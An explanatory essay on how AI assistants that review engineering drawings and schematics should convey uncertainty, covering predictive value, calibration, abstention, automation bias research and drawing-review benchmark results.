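# How AI design review assistants should communicate uncertainty to engineers

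## What design review is and what an AI assistant adds to it

In a design review, engineers formally check a design before anyone releases, builds or certifies it. They work from documents (drawings, 3D models, circuit schematics, calculations, specifications) and look for defects while these can still be fixed by editing a file instead of rebuilding. Several companies now sell AI assistants for this work. An assistant reads the same documents and reports possible defects for an engineer to judge. Each report, called a flag, points to a specific place in the design.

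The assistant sometimes flags parts of a design that are sound and misses real defects, so the engineer has to decide how much weight to give a flag or the absence of one, usually without time to redo the assistant's work. How well the engineer decides depends a good deal on what the assistant communicates about its own uncertainty.

### What reviewers check and who signs

Much of the checking is comparison. A reviewer adds up the dimensions along a part and compares the sum with the overall length, or checks that two parts still fit when both are at the limits of their tolerances (the permitted deviations from each nominal size). If a callout on sheet 12 refers to a detail on sheet 30, the reviewer checks that the detail exists and shows the right thing. To check conformity with standards, the reviewer compares the design with a building code or a component datasheet.

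People who build tests for AI systems have produced a fair sample of such defects by planting them on purpose, which is called seeding. For *AEC-Bench* (2026), a test set on construction drawings, experts seeded real drawing packages with mismatched callout labels, broken cross-references and swapped specification values. *MechVQA* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes similar edits to mechanical drawings, in which experts removed necessary dimensions, added redundant annotations and put in wrong sizes and drafting symbols.

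Fitness for purpose is harder to check from the document alone. *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a set of US Food and Drug Administration training slides by Tartal, describes the design of a portable medical device. An early requirement gives the weight as 3 lb ± 1 kg, and a careful reader can catch the mixed units without knowing anything about the device. Later the review team realises that lifeguards and Coast Guard crews will carry it at sea along with their other equipment, and has to reconsider a weight that met the written requirement. The slides make a related distinction between verification ("I made the device correctly") and validation ("I made the correct device").

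Who takes part varies by industry. The FDA rule that Tartal explains, in force since February 2026, requires device makers to have a suitable team review the design at suitable stages and record the results and actions. The rule incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, which, according to the consultancy ComplyGuru, calls for representatives of the functions concerned with each stage. The US Army Corps of Engineers reviews designs at 35, 65, 95 and 100 percent completion, according to a presentation from the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024). Each group reviews its own area, and an independent technical review checks assumptions, calculations, completeness and compliance with standards. At NASA, under the practice in *Critical Design Review* (1995), a review board sends its findings to the responsible manager, who writes a response to each, and the authority that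 convened the review approves the responses.

The people who design and review a project sign for the result. On the US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) form *A-E Quality Control Certification* (2021), the lead designer vouches for the assumptions, the calculations and the clarity of the drawings. The review certificate in USACE's *ER 1110-3-12* also covers whether the product meets the stakeholder's functional needs. Licensed engineers in the United States also put a personal seal on plans. In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors forbids engineers from sealing work unless they were in "responsible charge" of it, meaning they directly controlled and supervised it. Under these guidelines, the engineer keeps complete responsibility however much AI helped, and must be able to reproduce the output without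 AI. The trade magazine *Building Enclosure* reports that the registration boards for architects take the same view of the architect's seal.

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics case from the National Society of Professional Engineers, considers an engineer who had an AI drafting tool produce plans and gave them only a cursory review. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The society's ethics board objected to the engineer sealing the plans without keeping responsible charge, not to the use of the tool itself. The same rule applies to an AI tool that reviews designs rather than drawing them. Any confidence the assistant reports is advice to the engineer who signs, who remains fully responsible for the design.

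### What present assistants do

Electronics engineers already run electrical rule checks, which find unconnected pins and short circuits, and design rule checks, which find copper traces that are too narrow or too close together. Dumont, Herbert and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRCY* that such checks catch only errors that somebody anticipated and wrote a rule for. For example, a rule check can confirm that a microcontroller's reset pin is connected, but not that it is connected to the reset circuit shown in the manufacturer's datasheet, which can exceed 100 pages. If an error like this survives review, the company has to manufacture the board again, which typically costs tens of thousands of dollars and causes weeks to months of delay.

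DRCY, made by AllSpice, is meant to fill that gap. When an engineer submits a schematic for review, the software sorts the components into functional groups, fetches the datasheet for each part, extracts the pin descriptions and electrical limits, and compares the schematic with them pin by pin. It then posts comments on the design, each with a table of verdicts, the reasoning, a link to the datasheet and a highlighted piece of the schematic. A ten-page schematic takes less than 20 minutes. Dumont and colleagues, who work for AllSpice, provide good evidence of what the product does, but they report no error rates, so their paper doesn't show how often it is right. *Can AI Really Review a Schematic?* (2026), an article another vendor contributed to Electronic Design, argues that such software counts as an engineering tool only if it provides traceability.

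In construction, Buildcheck reads drawings from several disciplines and looks for conflicts between them, such as mismatched fire ratings, missing power supplies and clashing service connections. Thibault reports in *Trust but verify* (2026) that Novo Construction, a contractor in Menlo Park, California, uses it to compare drawing packages, which is tedious to do by hand. Another customer, the developer AvalonBay, traditionally reviewed its drawings manually, according to Engineering News-Record. Buildcheck's chief executive, Alexander Michalatos, says in an interview with Construction Executive, *A New Vision for AI* (2026), that a first run on a customer's drawings usually turns up dozens to hundreds of issues that the customer's experienced team had missed. He does not say how many other flags turned out to be wrong, so the claim is weak evidence of accuracy. According to the same interview,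 construction experts verify every AI output before the customer sees it, so the software's raw error rate could be quite different from the one customers experience.

CoLab says that, for mechanical drawings, its software identifies potential errors, checks defined manufacturing constraints and retrieves engineering information. It also says the software cannot determine whether a flagged issue warrants a design change.

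### Three kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a flag arrives with the label "60% confident". The engineer cannot tell from the label what the 60% is about.

An assistant may be unsure whether what it found is a defect. For example, it may correctly read two dimensions that disagree, but a general note on another sheet may explain the difference. Resolving this takes more knowledge of the design, which can come from the note, the relevant standard or the designer.

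Even when a defect is certain, how much it matters may be unclear. CoLab gives the example of a tolerance that violates a standard but has an approved manufacturing exception. The software was right to find the violation, but nobody should change the drawing. At the other extreme, Michalatos counts undersized electrical feeds to fire pumps among the most severe inconsistencies that Buildcheck catches. Most engineers would rather look into a 20% chance of an undersized feed than a 95% chance of a misnumbered detail.

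An assistant may also be unable to read an item because a scan is too coarse, a symbol is unfamiliar or a datasheet is missing, and it then has no evidence about whether the item is right or wrong. Construction drawings are awkward to read because symbols vary from firm to firm. Ability can also differ within a single sheet. Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues (2026) found in *AECV-Bench* that models from late 2025 read the text on building drawings far more reliably than they counted doors and windows. Newer models may well do better, but reading an item is still different from judging it, and Kou and colleagues build this distinction into their test by grouping recognition, reasoning and judging questions separately.

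A single confidence figure does not show why the assistant is uncertain. Suppose one flag involves a clearly printed dimension and a debatable rule. The assistant has a 95% chance of having read the dimension correctly and, if it did, there is a 60% chance that the dimension breaks the rule. A second flag involves a smudged dimension and a clear rule, with the two percentages swapped. Assuming a misread dimension is never a real defect, both flags have the same chance of being right, 0.95 × 0.60 = 57%. But the engineer resolves the first by interpreting a standard and the second by opening the original file, which may take a minute. Showing only "57%" for both leaves out the information the engineer needs to choose the next step. Importance fits even less well into the figure because it is not a probability. Multiplying confidence by a severity score produces a number that developers can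 use to sort flags but that nobody can check against an error rate.

DRCY internally assesses its datasheet extractions separately from its verdicts on the pins. One component scores each extraction on a ten-point scale, with the largest weight on how completely it covers the pin functions, and the software tries another source if the score is too low. DRCY then runs the same analysis several times in parallel to reach its verdicts, and gives higher confidence to findings that recur. Agreement between runs is evidence that a verdict is consistent, but not that the datasheet was read correctly, because every run uses the same extraction and an error in it can affect them all. In the paper's description, the comments that engineers receive include the verdicts and the link to the datasheet, but not the extraction score.

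### A worked package

An example with invented numbers makes the remaining vocabulary easier to learn. A package of drawings contains 1,000 checkable items, such as dimensions, callouts and specification values, and 40 of them are defective. The assistant flags 32 of the defective items and 48 sound ones.

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 912 | 920 |
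| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The 48 flagged items without defects are false flags, and the 8 defective items without flags are misses. The base rate, the share of checked items that are defective, is 40/1,000, or 4%. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that point to a real defect, is 32/80, or 40%. An item without a flag still has an 8/920 chance, about 0.9%, of being defective.

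A PPV of 40% may look poor for an assistant that catches 80% of the defects and wrongly flags only 5% of the sound items. It is that low because there are 24 sound items for every defective one, so even a 5% error rate on the sound items produces more false flags than correct ones. With the same rates, an assistant checking a rough early package with 200 defects in 1,000 items produces 160 correct flags and 40 false ones, for a PPV of 80%. In a nearly finished package with 10 defects in 1,000 items, it produces 8 correct flags and about 50 false ones, and the PPV falls to about 14%. A vendor therefore cannot honestly quote one PPV for a product, and a team that found the flags useful at the 35 percent review may find them much less reliable at the 95 percent review if the earlier rounds removed most of the defects.

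The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well a person or a tool tells defects from sound items, whatever their readiness to flag. The formula is

d′ = z(share of defects flagged) − z(share of sound items flagged),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the package, d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.05) = 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. Pure guessing gives 0. Now let the developer raise the bar for flagging until the assistant flags only 1% of the sound items. On the usual assumption that the evidence for defective and for sound items follows two bell curves of equal width, d′ stays at 2.5 and the assistant finds about 23 defects with about 10 false flags. The PPV climbs to roughly 70%, and the misses go from 8 to 17. The flags look better, but the assistant is no better at telling defects from sound items. Researchers can calculate the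 same index for an engineer alone, or for engineer and assistant as a team.

An engineer who receives the original 80 flags can depend on the assistant in two ways. Compliance means acting on a flag when the assistant gives one. Reliance on silence means treating the absence of a flag as proof that the item is sound. An engineer can do one without the other. For example, someone tired of false flags may stop acting on them but still skip everything the assistant left unmarked. In this package, an engineer who always relies on silence leaves a fifth of all the defects in the design, but doing so is very tempting because 99.1% of the unflagged items are sound.

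Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the evidence supports. It leads to two kinds of error. An engineer makes a commission error by acting on wrong advice from the tool, such as "correcting" one of the 48 sound items because the assistant flagged it. In work on software review, a near equivalent is over-reliance, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines as accepting an incorrect AI output. An engineer makes an omission error by overlooking a problem, such as one of the 8 misses, because the assistant did not report it. Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means checking less than one should because the automation usually works. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the assistant's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

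An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If it marked all 80 flags "90%", 72 should be real, but only 32 are. If it marked them all "40%", it would be perfectly calibrated on this package, but the engineer still wouldn't know which flag to open first. Graded flags, which carry one of several levels of likelihood, can help with this. If the assistant marked 20 flags "likely", 18 of them real, and 60 "possible", 14 of them real, the engineer would know to start with the "likely" ones.

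Abstention means that the tool reports that it cannot judge an item instead of guessing, and coverage is the share of items that it does judge. *Code Review is a Conversation* (2026), on software review, lists abstaining as one of an assistant's options, along with asking a question, requesting evidence and escalating to a human reviewer. An assistant can abstain from a discussion between programmers by staying silent, but in design review silence about an item looks the same as clearing it, so the assistant has to say when it abstains. Suppose that 50 of the 920 unflagged items are on a badly scanned sheet that the assistant could not read, and that 2 of the 8 misses are among them. Those 50 items have a 4% chance of being defective, the same as if nobody had checked them, while the other 870 have a chance of about 0.7%. If the assistant reported 95% coverage and named the sheet, the engineer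 would know to check it.

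## How engineers over-use and under-use an assistant's findings

An engineer can know that an unflagged item may be defective and still not check it. Much of the research on why people do this comes from aviation and other work in which an operator supervises a machine while doing something else. Researchers have also documented the opposite error, rejecting advice that would have helped. The few experiments with engineers found both errors.

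### Complacency as a problem of attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which other researchers had mostly treated as separate subjects. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The operator can't attend fully to everything, and gives less attention to the automated task because it usually goes well unattended.

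This helps to explain why experts are not immune. Experienced engineers can recognize a wrong tolerance, but only if they look at it. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not overcome it. They also found that automation bias affects both groups, whether they work alone or in teams, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. A sentence in the user guide telling engineers to check everything is therefore unlikely to do much. Training may still reduce the bias, though, even if it doesn't prevent it.

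Practice with a good tool can even make over-reliance worse, since each correct result gives engineers another reason to put their attention elsewhere. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation to a tree: it helps while it stands, but the higher it is, the harder it falls. If a developer cuts the assistant's misses from 20% of defects to 5%, the assistant is better, but engineers may then catch a smaller share of the defects it still misses.

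### Wrong advice and missing advice

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two ways a decision aid can fail. The aid can give incorrect advice, which triggers automation bias, or give no advice when it should have, in which case the user's response reflects complacency. The paper examines an aid's first failure after it had worked correctly many times, when a user has the most reason to trust it.

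In design review, incorrect advice usually means a false flag and missing advice means a miss. A false flag directs the engineer to a place in the drawing where the evidence against it may be in plain view. The engineer makes a commission error by looking at that evidence, or choosing not to, and then changing a sound item. An omission error can happen without any decision, because a miss doesn't direct the engineer to anything in the drawing.

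Design review differs somewhat from the experiment. When an aid normally gives advice on every case, missing advice is easy to notice. An assistant that flags 80 items out of 1,000 leaves most of the package unflagged even when it works perfectly, so the 8 defects it misses look the same in its output as the 912 sound items. An assistant may also report that an item is correct, for example that a pin matches its datasheet. If that report is wrong, the engineer overlooks a defect because of incorrect advice and can later point to a written assurance.

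### The jet engine bracket experiments

The most detailed evidence on engineers comes from Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025), in *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*. They asked 90 people to choose the better of two jet engine brackets from a public General Electric design challenge, 30 times each. Of the 90, 82 were students and five were working professionals, and all had taken at least one university course in structural or solid mechanics. For each pair, participants saw rotatable 3D models, the simulated deformation under load, and a graph of each bracket's mass and maximum displacement (how far it moves under load). In the first experiment, 33 people weighed mass against displacement. In the second, 57 people also had to consider manufacturing time, and half of them saw an additional bracket as an example meant to explain the suggestion.

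A suggestion accompanied every pair. The instructions said it came from an optimisation model trained on many designs and might not always be right. The researchers had actually worked it out by sorting all 381 designs in their dataset into layers. The first layer contained the designs that no other design improved on in one objective without being worse in another. They then removed those designs and repeated the procedure on the rest to form each later layer, counting designs from earlier layers as better. The suggestion pointed to the better design in 15 pairs and to the worse one in 6, so it was correct 71% of the time when there was a correct answer. In the other 9 pairs, both designs came from the same layer and the suggestion was arbitrary.

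The results, as medians across participants, were as follows.

| | Two objectives | Three objectives | Three objectives with example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the suggestion when one design was better | 57% | 62% | 62% |
| Chose the better design | 76% | 76% | 75% |
| Chose the better design when the suggestion was right | 73% | 76% | 73% |
| Chose the better design when the suggestion was wrong | 83% | 67% | 83% |
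| Followed an arbitrary suggestion | 78% | 45% | 44% |
| Estimated how often the suggestion was right | 70% | 70% | 60% |

The suggestions were correct 71% of the time, so someone who always picked the better design would have followed them that often. Participants followed them significantly less often, which Nandy and colleagues interpret as under-use. In the two-objective task, participants rejected roughly a quarter of the correct suggestions and accepted about a sixth of the wrong ones. They still did slightly better than the 71% they would have scored by accepting every suggestion. No group worked without suggestions, so these experiments can't show whether the suggestions helped.

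*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, possibly because they expect a machine to be flawless and react strongly when it errs. But the participants who saw no example guessed that 70% of the suggestions were correct, and the true figure was 71%, so ignorance of the error rate doesn't explain the under-use. Knowing the rate does not help anyone pick out the 29% that are wrong. The correlation between trust, an attitude, and dependence, a behaviour, is also often low, according to slides from the National Academies, so a questionnaire about how much engineers trust the assistant is a poor guide to what they do with its flags.

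Some of the disagreement was about what "better" meant. The sorting gave every objective equal weight, but some participants put strength first because the bracket was for an aircraft, and others considered the distribution of stress, which the suggestion ignored. Their choices counted as errors whenever they departed from the sorting, although these engineers might well have been right in a real project. Similarly, an engineer who dismisses a flag because the manufacturer has an approved exception would look the same in the data as one who wrongly ignores it, so frequent dismissals do not by themselves prove under-use.

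With two equally good designs and two objectives, participants followed the arbitrary suggestion 78% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With three objectives, they followed it no more often than chance. Nandy and colleagues suggest that the simpler task gave people too little to decide on, so they used the suggestion as a tie-breaker, while many participants with three objectives ranked them and decided for themselves. When the researchers repeated the sorting with a margin for near-ties, participants still over-used the suggestion with two objectives, but the result with three objectives depended on the size of the margin. I expect the same risk of over-use with flags on matters of judgement, such as a note that one reviewer would call ambiguous and another would accept.

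 If the engineer has no criterion of their own for such a note, an arbitrary flag may settle the question.

The example that one group saw was another bracket from the same layer as the suggested one. It had no detectable effect on their choices, and they split 15 to 14 on whether it had helped. Their higher score for rejecting wrong suggestions (83% against 67%) is a difference of only one pair, since each person saw six such pairs.

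These experiments only partly resemble design review. Every pair came with a suggestion, so they don't show how people rely on an assistant when it flags nothing, and picking the wrong bracket is a cruder error than many false flags. The suggestions were also only 71% reliable. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites work by Wickens and Dixon that puts a threshold at 70–75% reliability, below which an aid may leave people worse off than no aid, so a good deal of scepticism was reasonable.

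### Confidence in the assistant and in oneself

*Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, a Carnegie Mellon University paper by Leah Chong and colleagues, describes an experiment on how such scepticism develops. Participants designed a truss, a framework of bars, and aimed for a high strength-to-weight ratio. At each step they could accept or reject an AI's suggestion for the next move. The AI's accuracy varied and sometimes changed without notice.

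The designers' confidence in the AI started high, then fell rapidly if the AI was right 20% of the time but stayed stable if it was right 80% of the time, according to Nandy and colleagues, who set their own accuracy level with this work in mind. The designers' confidence in themselves was unaffected by the AI's accuracy at first, but dropped when the accuracy changed, even if the AI had improved. Designers also drew wrong conclusions from feedback about both the AI and themselves.

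A design team could see such a change even if nobody changed the software. In the earlier example, the PPV fell from 80% on a rough package to 14% on a nearly finished one, although the assistant's error rates stayed the same. An engineer who moved from the first package to the second would find that a much larger share of the flags were false, for no apparent reason.

In the truss study, as Nandy and colleagues summarise it, designers with less confidence in themselves and more in the AI were less likely to accept its suggestions, the opposite of what one might expect. A companion study with chess positions found the more intuitive pattern, in which a poor AI lowered people's confidence in themselves and they could then begin to rely on its bad suggestions. Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan (2022), in *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*, add that the effects of self-confidence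 and competence depend on how accurate the AI is. That makes sense, since a designer who ignores the AI avoids its mistakes when it is inaccurate but misses useful suggestions when it is accurate. Because the results depend so much on the task, a manager has no sound basis for assuming that either confident or hesitant engineers are the safe ones.

### Whether experts do better

Parasuraman and Manzey established that experts are susceptible to automation bias, which leaves open whether they are less susceptible than other people. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, think that they are, at least in their own work. Nine of the studies they collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of those that found it had recruited crowd workers from Amazon's online marketplace for tasks in which they had no knowledge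 or stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others gave experts a task unlike anything in their jobs. Where experts did a task that matched their own work, researchers found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. (The breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the counts are approximate.)

Ziadeh and Knoche attribute much of the difference to incentives, since crowd workers want to finish quickly and have little reason to check. If so, the survey's results reflect motivation as much as expertise, and a tired engineer with a deadline may behave somewhat like a crowd worker. Most of the studies that found bias also asked for predictions, which are harder than judging what is already on the page. However, Ziadeh and Knoche also warn that searching through images or text is tiring and that users may end up looking only at what the AI has highlighted, which applies directly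 to drawings.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to biased judgement than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Cadets learn about military decision-making and working with AI, but they also differ from the public in other ways, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that the training made the difference.

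*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes a pathology study in which 28 professionals, more than half with over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's prediction on the screen, and their average error fell. But direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also counted how often experts followed the AI across that threshold. This happened in 67 of 560 estimates, of which 29 changed from wrong to right and 38 from right to wrong. An aid can therefore reduce average error and still cause more pass-or-fail mistakes than it corrects.

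Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by all 560 estimates to get an automation bias rate of about 7%. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the risk from a wrong prediction is higher than 7%. However, every expert worked alone first and with the AI second, and no group repeated the task without it. Some of the 38 may have occurred only because pathologists' estimates of tumour cells vary a lot.

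More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Reliance averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the prediction) to 1 (adopting it completely), and it fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, a difference of 0.18 between the least and the most experienced. Participants who were confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less, but those who were confident in their aided estimates relied on it more. An engineer's confidence after reading a flag may therefore come partly from the flag itself.

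Relying less on a tool helps only when the tool is wrong. Nandy and colleagues cite forecasting experiments in which experts were less accurate than non-experts because they discounted an algorithm's advice. The evidence as a whole suggests that expertise in the task reduces over-use without removing it, and brings some risk of under-use. This is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias.

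Software testing is closer to design review than pathology is, and *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) lists ways to over-rely on an AI agent that writes and runs tests. An engineer might treat logs as sufficient evidence without checking their relevance, or assume that the agent will ask for help when it needs it. In one scenario, an agent reports no failures but has tested inputs only one interaction at a time. The equivalent in design review would be an assistant that reports no conflicting fire ratings after comparing only two of the five sets of drawings. Enoiu studied no participants and calls the list a working taxonomy, so it is useful for deciding what to look for but doesn't show how often these errors happen.

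### From control rooms to design review

Unlike a control room operator, an engineer checking a drawing does not have to keep a process running at the same time. The engineer can stop, open another sheet and come back tomorrow, which should make complacency less likely. It does not remove the risk, though. Rosbach and colleagues note that researchers have also observed automation bias in people doing a single task, possibly in part because the output is hard to verify.

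The flags may be the competing task. In the worked package, the engineer has 80 flags to judge and 920 other items to search, often in the same few hours. Each flag is specific and needs an answer, while the search is open-ended and nobody notices if it stops early. If attention works as Parasuraman and Manzey describe, dismissing the 48 false flags takes some time away from the search for the 8 misses. This is an inference from their account, not a result from design review.

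The effects of time pressure probably carry over to design review too. Participants made half of the pathology estimates under a ten-second countdown, and with it they followed the AI more closely overall. They abandoned correct judgements no more often (19 of 280 in both conditions), but when they did, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. Rosbach and colleagues point out that real pressure in pathology comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown, and the same is true for an engineer with four packages to review by Friday.

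A team can require a written response to every flag, as NASA does for the findings of its review boards. This should make thoughtless acceptance or dismissal harder, but it doesn't help with unflagged items, which get no response. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people made fewer corrections to an AI's output when correcting it took effort. A response form therefore encourages commission errors if dismissing a flag takes a paragraph and accepting it takes a click.

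Engineers also discover the assistant's false flags much sooner than its misses. A proper check exposes a false flag immediately, but a miss may surface months later on a building site, when nobody remembers what the assistant flagged. In the worked package, the assistant is right about 944 of the 1,000 items, but an engineer working through its 80 flags finds that 48 are false. That engineer could easily start ignoring flags, as operators do with an alarm that is often false, and continue to trust the assistant on items it didn't flag because no misses have surfaced yet.

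### What complacency costs in the worked package

Suppose an engineer working alone finds 24 of the package's 40 defects (60%) and is equally likely to find the defects the assistant flags and those it misses. Suppose also that the engineer accepts every correct flag. The number of defects the two find together then depends on how thoroughly the engineer searches the unflagged items.

| | Found among the 32 flagged defects | Found among the 8 misses | Total found | Left in the design |
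|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 19.2 | 4.8 | 24 | 16 |
| With assistant, full search | 32 | 4.8 | 36.8 | 3.2 |
| With assistant, finding only 20% of the misses | 32 | 1.6 | 33.6 | 6.4 |
| With assistant, no search | 32 | 0 | 32 | 8 |
| With assistant, full search, a quarter of correct flags dismissed | 24 | 4.8 | 28.8 | 11.2 |

A complacent engineer with the assistant still finds many more defects than a diligent engineer without it, 33.6 against 24. The assistant is a success by that measure, but a manager who compares only these totals will miss the harm from complacency. Twice as many defects remain in the design as when the engineer uses the assistant and still searches fully. The engineer is the only check on the 8 defects that the assistant cannot see, and with the assistant introduced, the engineer now finds two-thirds fewer of them, 1.6 instead of 4.8.

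How much this matters depends on which defects the assistant misses. If it mainly compares documents, it will tend to miss requirements that are consistent on paper but wrong in use, like the weight of the medical device that lifeguards had to carry at sea. An engineer may find more than 60% of these, in which case complacency causes more missed defects than the table shows. If the assistant misses defects because scans are illegible, the engineer may struggle with them too, and a full search would gain less.

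The same numbers explain why engineers are tempted to stop searching. An engineer working alone finds one defect for every 42 items checked. After the assistant has removed the 32 defects it can find, a full search yields one for every 192. At a minute per item, the search takes about 15 hours, or a little over three hours per defect. That time is well spent on a circuit board, where one surviving error can cost tens of thousands of dollars, but it is a lot to spend finding a misnumbered detail, so an engineer who deliberately searches less where little is at stake is not being complacent.

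Under-use can leave more defects in a design than complacency does. An engineer who searches everything but dismisses a quarter of the correct flags leaves in 8 defects that the assistant had found. Participants in the two-objective bracket task rejected close to that share of correct suggestions. In the same package, complacency results in 3.2 missed defects. An engineer who made both mistakes would find 25.6 defects, barely more than the 24 that the same engineer finds without the assistant.

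## Measuring how often the assistant is right

An assistant's output doesn't show the defects it missed, so a team can't count them by reading the flags. The team has to run the assistant on drawings with known defects.

### Building a test set

The quickest way to get drawings with known defects is to plant the defects. An engineer lists the types of defect that matter to the firm and adds several of each to finished drawing packages. For *AEC-Bench*, experts chose pages from public drawing packages and edited the text without disturbing its alignment. They then checked each edit by comparing the text and pixels before and after. An edit that leaves a visible seam lets the assistant find the defect without understanding the drawing, and an accidental change elsewhere adds an unrecorded defect.

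People tend to plant defects that are too easy to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and had to start again because the first set was too basic to tell the systems apart. The final 100 errors included deletions as well as false statements. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that none found were all deletions. The equivalent in a drawing is a missing dimension or note, and a test set without such omissions would overstate the share of defects the assistant finds.

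The set also needs sound drawings, because seeded defects alone don't reveal false flags. In Litvak's test, the best system made 512 comments, and nobody knows how many of those that didn't match a seeded defect were right, since the original papers had errors of their own. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a better test for scientific code, with 65 seeded defects and 69 harmless changes. The eight AI models that reviewed the code found between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them, and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 harmless changes. Ranking the models by defects found would have put those that rejected the most sound code at the top. Including harmless edits in drawings also prevents an assistant from scoring well just by noticing that somebody has edited the page.

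Planted defects may still differ from the ones engineers make, so a firm should add real ones from its archive, pairing each drawing as issued with its corrected revision. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) does this for software, using 265 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and their repaired versions. Eight AI reviewers found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. In most of the misses, the reviewer had commented on the right file but misdiagnosed the problem, so a firm should count a defect as found only if the assistant identifies both where it is and what is wrong. The archive will still lack defects that nobody found.

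The scoring is worth testing too. In *CivilCADBench*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) put ten kinds of fault into 232 correct drawing files to check that their scoring program penalised real errors and ignored harmless differences.

### What AEC-Bench found

*AEC-Bench*, published in March 2026, tested four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) on 196 tasks of nine types. The models worked as agents that could search the files and run their own code. Each model did every task once with ordinary PDF tools and once with extra tools that extract text, layout and cross-references, supplied by Nomic, the company behind the benchmark. The scores below are averages over the four models, out of 100, with partial credit for incomplete answers.

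| Task | Number of tasks | Ordinary tools | With Nomic's tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer technical questions about a detail | 14 | 46 | 79 |
| Check detail titles against what is drawn | 15 | 63 | 62 |
| Check that callouts describe what they point to | 14 | 25 | 29 |
| Find cross-references without a valid target | 51 | 75 | 72 |
| Find every reference to a given detail | 24 | 71 | 71 |
| Compare the sheet index with the title blocks | 14 | 81 | 82 |
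| Locate the right file, sheet and detail | 12 | 75 | 94 |
| Find conflicts between specifications and drawings | 16 | 39 | 59 |
| Check a contractor's submittals against the requirements | 36 | 13 | 19 |

The agents often couldn't find the right sheet, so they failed before they could reason about it. Nomic's tools, which make sheets easier to find, raised scores by 19 to 32 points on the three tasks that depend most on finding the right sheet. They made little difference where an agent had to follow a line from a note to an object. Nomic has an interest in this result, but it fits how the agents worked. In 77% of runs, they extracted plain text from the PDFs, which loses the position of the words relative to the linework.

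The agents did badly on submittal review for a different reason. They reported too many findings, many of them false. The task also requires professional judgement, so the answer key may be at fault in some of the cases where the agents disagreed with it.

### Results with newer models

All four models have since been superseded. *Evidence-Grounded Constraint Checking in Construction Documents* (Mushkani, Bérard and Koseki, 2026) re-ran 160 of the tasks in July 2026 with two GPT-5.6 and two Gemini models. Each model received a fixed packet of up to 12 text excerpts and four images instead of searching for evidence, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the table. On the 40 tasks that these four models all attempted, with the better of two packets, they passed 41% of the defective documents and failed 29% of the sound ones. The models were much worse at naming the defect. In one task,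 they gave the right verdict in 18 of 20 runs but identified the broken reference in only seven. The automatic matching was strict and may have rejected some valid paraphrases.

Models have since become much better at reading drawings. Zheng and colleagues tested them with questions about real bridge and tunnel drawings. On questions about single sheets, GPT-6 Astra answered 93% correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 72%. On 330 questions that needed several sheets, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1% when given the relevant sheets and 94.5% when it had to find them in a unit of about 30 pages, so this model has little trouble finding the right sheet in clean drawings. Published re-runs of *AEC-Bench* appear to stop at GPT-5.6, and current models would probably score much higher. However, the questions in Zheng and colleagues' study indicated what to look for, whereas a reviewer has to notice defects that nobody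 has mentioned.

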